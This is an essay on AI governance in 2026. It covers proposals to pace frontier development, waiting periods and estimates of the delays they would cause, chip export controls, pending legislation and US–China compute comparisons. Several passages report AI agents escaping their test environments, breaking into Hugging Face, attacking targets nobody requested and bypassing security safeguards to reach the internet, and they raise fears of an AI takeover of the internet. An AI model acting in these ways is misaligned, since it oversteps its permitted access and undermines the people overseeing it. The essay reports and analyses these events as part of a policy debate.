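In June President Trump issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), described these arrangements as a licensing system in practice.

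The June withdrawal is the clearest case in 2026 of an identifiable actor changing when people could use a model. One department did it using a power it already had. But withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from doing research, and Anthropic set another record in November.

OpenAI's pauses came after its own controls failed. Over the summer its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

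OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). These tests check whether a model does what its developers intend. By mid-November, Astra's successor had roughly tied the record on Epoch's index, so two pauses and a cancelled release had no visible effect on public charts. The record might be higher without them, but only OpenAI could know by how much.

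Anthropic's delay was different because no incident forced it. Dario Amodei said he wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

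Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours had spread that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Still, the rise counts against the idea that the stock market always forces companies to go as fast as they can.

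### The two essays on pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since roughly the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

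He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He said they now have plenty to study.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

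According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with the proposal within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, and officials in Washington called the whole thing a hoax. Anthropic took the first step alone, and METR's evaluators began work there in October.

In the sequel, on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a law with five parts:

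1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A company must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly better model to improve the next one.
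5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme version, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

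Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could evolve, but proof of sufficient safeguards would be required before each new threshold. In a short commentary with the same title, the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair complaint about limits that the people bound by them can move at will, but it is too harsh on the thresholds, which could stop a model if somebody outside the company judged the proof.

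### How much time the steps would buy

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make later models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it immediately.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used the group's model of how AI takes over AI research to estimate the delays these steps would cause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delays below, which assume that a company applies the wait throughout the period in which AI research speeds up.

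| Step | Status | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic only, as an experiment | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposed | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler estimate, assuming that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calls the offer inadequate.

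The total delay is probably even less than 84 days, because the company keeps using its previous model while the new one waits. If each new model makes research 50 percent faster than the one before, the old model does in 14 days what the new one would have done in 9.3. Each wait therefore delays research by 4.7 days, and six waits delay it by 28. By the same arithmetic, six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by four to six months, close to Lifland's figures.

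Postponing one training run matters even less by this measure. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, which the delayed run can use. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice in the competition between companies, but it hardly changes when the world gets the technology.

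Häggström objects on moral grounds that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He is among the critics who want a company to raise awareness by stopping unilaterally. Rivals would need only months to reach the results the company would have produced, so nearly all of the benefit would have to come from the awareness. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos is a small precedent. It did not slow the atomic bomb, but he later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control for decades. A company that stopped would attract far more attention than one physicist did, but it would also give up its influence over the next model.

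### What is in force and what is only proposed

The strongest measures in force are American controls on chips. Chinese companies had found three ways around their shortage of compute: using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China, and training on the output of American models. According to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), the American government and American companies moved against all three in November. The Commerce Department introduced a new rule on remote access to American technology.

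Leaks of restricted chips to China were large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's restricted chips there draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which is more than a large nuclear reactor produces. The new rules may not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between enforcing the controls strictly and trading them away in deals with Beijing, and Rhodium's analysts expect something in between.

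Congress has passed nothing comparable for the companies that build the models. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest, putting government evaluators inside companies and allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow.

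Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. The trend may not hold for that long, but a law written for the models of December 2026 would apply to very different models by the time most of its measures started.

Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed. He also opposes weakening the ordinary rules that make companies pay for harm caused by carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but argues that liability alone is not enough. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so its incentive to prevent one is too weak.

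On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His office published the plan as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

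China's position is less hostile to limits than American talk of a race suggests. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay whose title translates as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's authority makes the essay better evidence of official thinking than the Global Times article that dismissed Amodei's motives, though the essay doesn't commit the government to anything.

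During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced modest steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. American officials who reject a moratorium are therefore willing to cooperate with China on narrower measures.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Officials who reject pacing usually say that China would catch up. Avi Parrack responded to them in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written in October for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. The US lead in models is only a few months, and the country could use that lead to work on safety without falling behind for long.

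A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If both companies devote the same share of their compute to research and their models are equally good, the American company could cut its research compute by 71 percent and still match the Chinese one. It could instead use twice as much compute for research as its rival, progress about 1.4 times as fast, and keep more than 40 percent of its research compute for safety.

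The other part of the argument concerns deployment, the use of finished models. If China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research, it has 0.5 units left to run AI workers. If the United States has 9 units and uses the same amount for research, it has 8.5 left, 17 times as much. The next table varies these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | American compute left for deployment, compared with China's |
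|---|---|
| Parrack's figures | 17 times |
| The American advantage is seven to one | 13 times |
| Four American companies each match all Chinese research | 14 times |
| Smuggled and rented chips give China half as much compute again | 11 times |

The seven-to-one figure comes from the writer Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. The conclusion about deployment still holds after all of these changes. Lennart Heim had reached it before the debate about pacing, arguing in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that a country with less compute can still build competitive models but cannot use them as widely.

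Parrack adds that pacing may not slow development. OpenAI lost about 25 days to its two pauses, plus the work on a model it never released. If a steadier pace prevents such accidents, it could be as fast as racing. This is possible, but the evidence comes from one company's setbacks in one summer, and OpenAI still had a record-tying model in November despite them.

The research part of the argument is more fragile than the deployment part. Parrack himself raises the objection that China could pool its compute in one national project. If the largest American company has a fifth of American compute, it has 1.8 times as much as all of China. Under the square-root rule, the company's research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as China's, and if it halved its research compute for safety, it would be slightly slower. The United States would then have to pool its own companies' work, which competition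 law and commercial rivalry make difficult.

Parrack concedes that China could erase the American lead overnight by stealing models or methods, and thinks pacing would give companies time to improve their security. Anthropic says its delay has already helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If Chinese companies make part of their progress by imitating American models, pacing would also give them less to imitate. Similarly, the Soviet Union might have built its atomic bomb years later without an American bomb to copy and fear.

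Parrack's comparison also assumes that chips under American control run American models. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the same data centres give Chinese models a platform to spread. America's ninefold lead in compute therefore doesn't give it quite nine times as many AI workers.

Lifland's more basic objection is that a purely American slowdown will end too soon. He thinks researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Parrack's figures make that fallback more plausible, because a country that can match its rival with a fraction of its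 compute can slow down a lot before it loses.

All of these arguments will have an effect only if a government wants to use them, and the president has said he wants to keep the American lead. The compute figures don't change his goal, but they remove one reason for refusing a cap on research. Under a cap, the United States could still run more AI systems than its rivals, which is what matters for most economic and military uses.

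### What each lever can move

The ways of steering AI act on different parts of its path, and most have a rough counterpart among weapons.

| Lever | What it mainly moves | Closest weapons case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on chips | Who leads, and when rivals catch up | Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium | Few countries built bombs |
| A cap on research compute | When capabilities arrive | A ban on missile flight tests | Nobody tried a complete one |
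| Release rules | When the public gets a model, and with what safeguards | Congress's limit of 50 MX missiles | Fewer missiles, equally accurate |
| Company policy | The order of safety work and new capabilities | The Navy's refusal of star sights | Lasted until its superiors wanted accuracy |
| National law | When and in what form, within one country | The closing of the Safeguard missile defence | The system closed |
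| Treaty | All five questions, if rivals keep to it | The missile defence and biological weapons treaties | One lasted 30 years, and the Soviet Union broke the other |

Controls on chips resemble controls on bomb material because both restrict something scarce that only a few suppliers can make. But millions of customers want fast chips and can rent them over the internet, while hardly anyone outside governments wants plutonium. Controls can also push a rival to become self-sufficient. After the United States stopped sharing atomic secrets in 1946, Britain built its own bomb within about six years, and Chinese developers are now turning to Huawei's chips. Since hardware shapes which AI methods succeed, the controls may change what kind of AI China develops as well as when. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the expected gap at up to nine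 months. That is useful, but much shorter than the decades that some countries have gone without the bomb.

A cap on the compute that companies spend on research would be the most direct way to delay AI progress. If the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, halving compute cuts that speed to about 71 percent of what it was, so a year of progress takes 17 months. Lifland prefers such caps to Amodei's thresholds. Inspectors can count chips, but judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough requires a science of risk assessment that hardly exists yet. A ban on flight tests was also attractive because inspectors could check compliance.

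Company policy works fastest. OpenAI stopped training within days. Anthropic's waiting period gives safety teams the newest model two weeks before the teams that build its successor, which changes the order of development even if it hardly delays the successor. Amodei says that rivals tend to copy such practices once recruits choose employers because of them. But a policy lasts only as long as the people in charge want it, and Anthropic describes its measures as experiments. The Navy's missile office had to build a more accurate missile once the defence secretary and Congress wanted one.

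A law would bind the companies that do not volunteer. Congress has shown that this can work by refusing to pay for weapons that the armed services badly wanted. The Senate's 1970 vote for a freeze on MIRV tests failed because it did not bind the Air Force. The speeches, drafts and principles of 2026 are closer to that nonbinding vote than to the closing of the Safeguard missile defense system.

Only an agreement with China could remove the reason for racing. The missile defence treaty lasted because each side could check the other by satellite, and the biological weapons treaty failed partly because nobody could check compliance. An AI agreement could be checked only in part. Inspectors could find a large data centre and estimate its power use from satellite images, but the images would not show whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside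 companies could tell, but a rival may be slow to admit them. Moscow accepted American inspectors at its missile bases only in 1987, after four decades of rivalry.

The terms would be as hard to agree on as the inspections, because each side would favour terms that made the other give up more, as in the MIRV talks of 1970. Halving both countries' research compute would preserve the United States' ninefold advantage, while setting the same ceiling for both would remove most of it.
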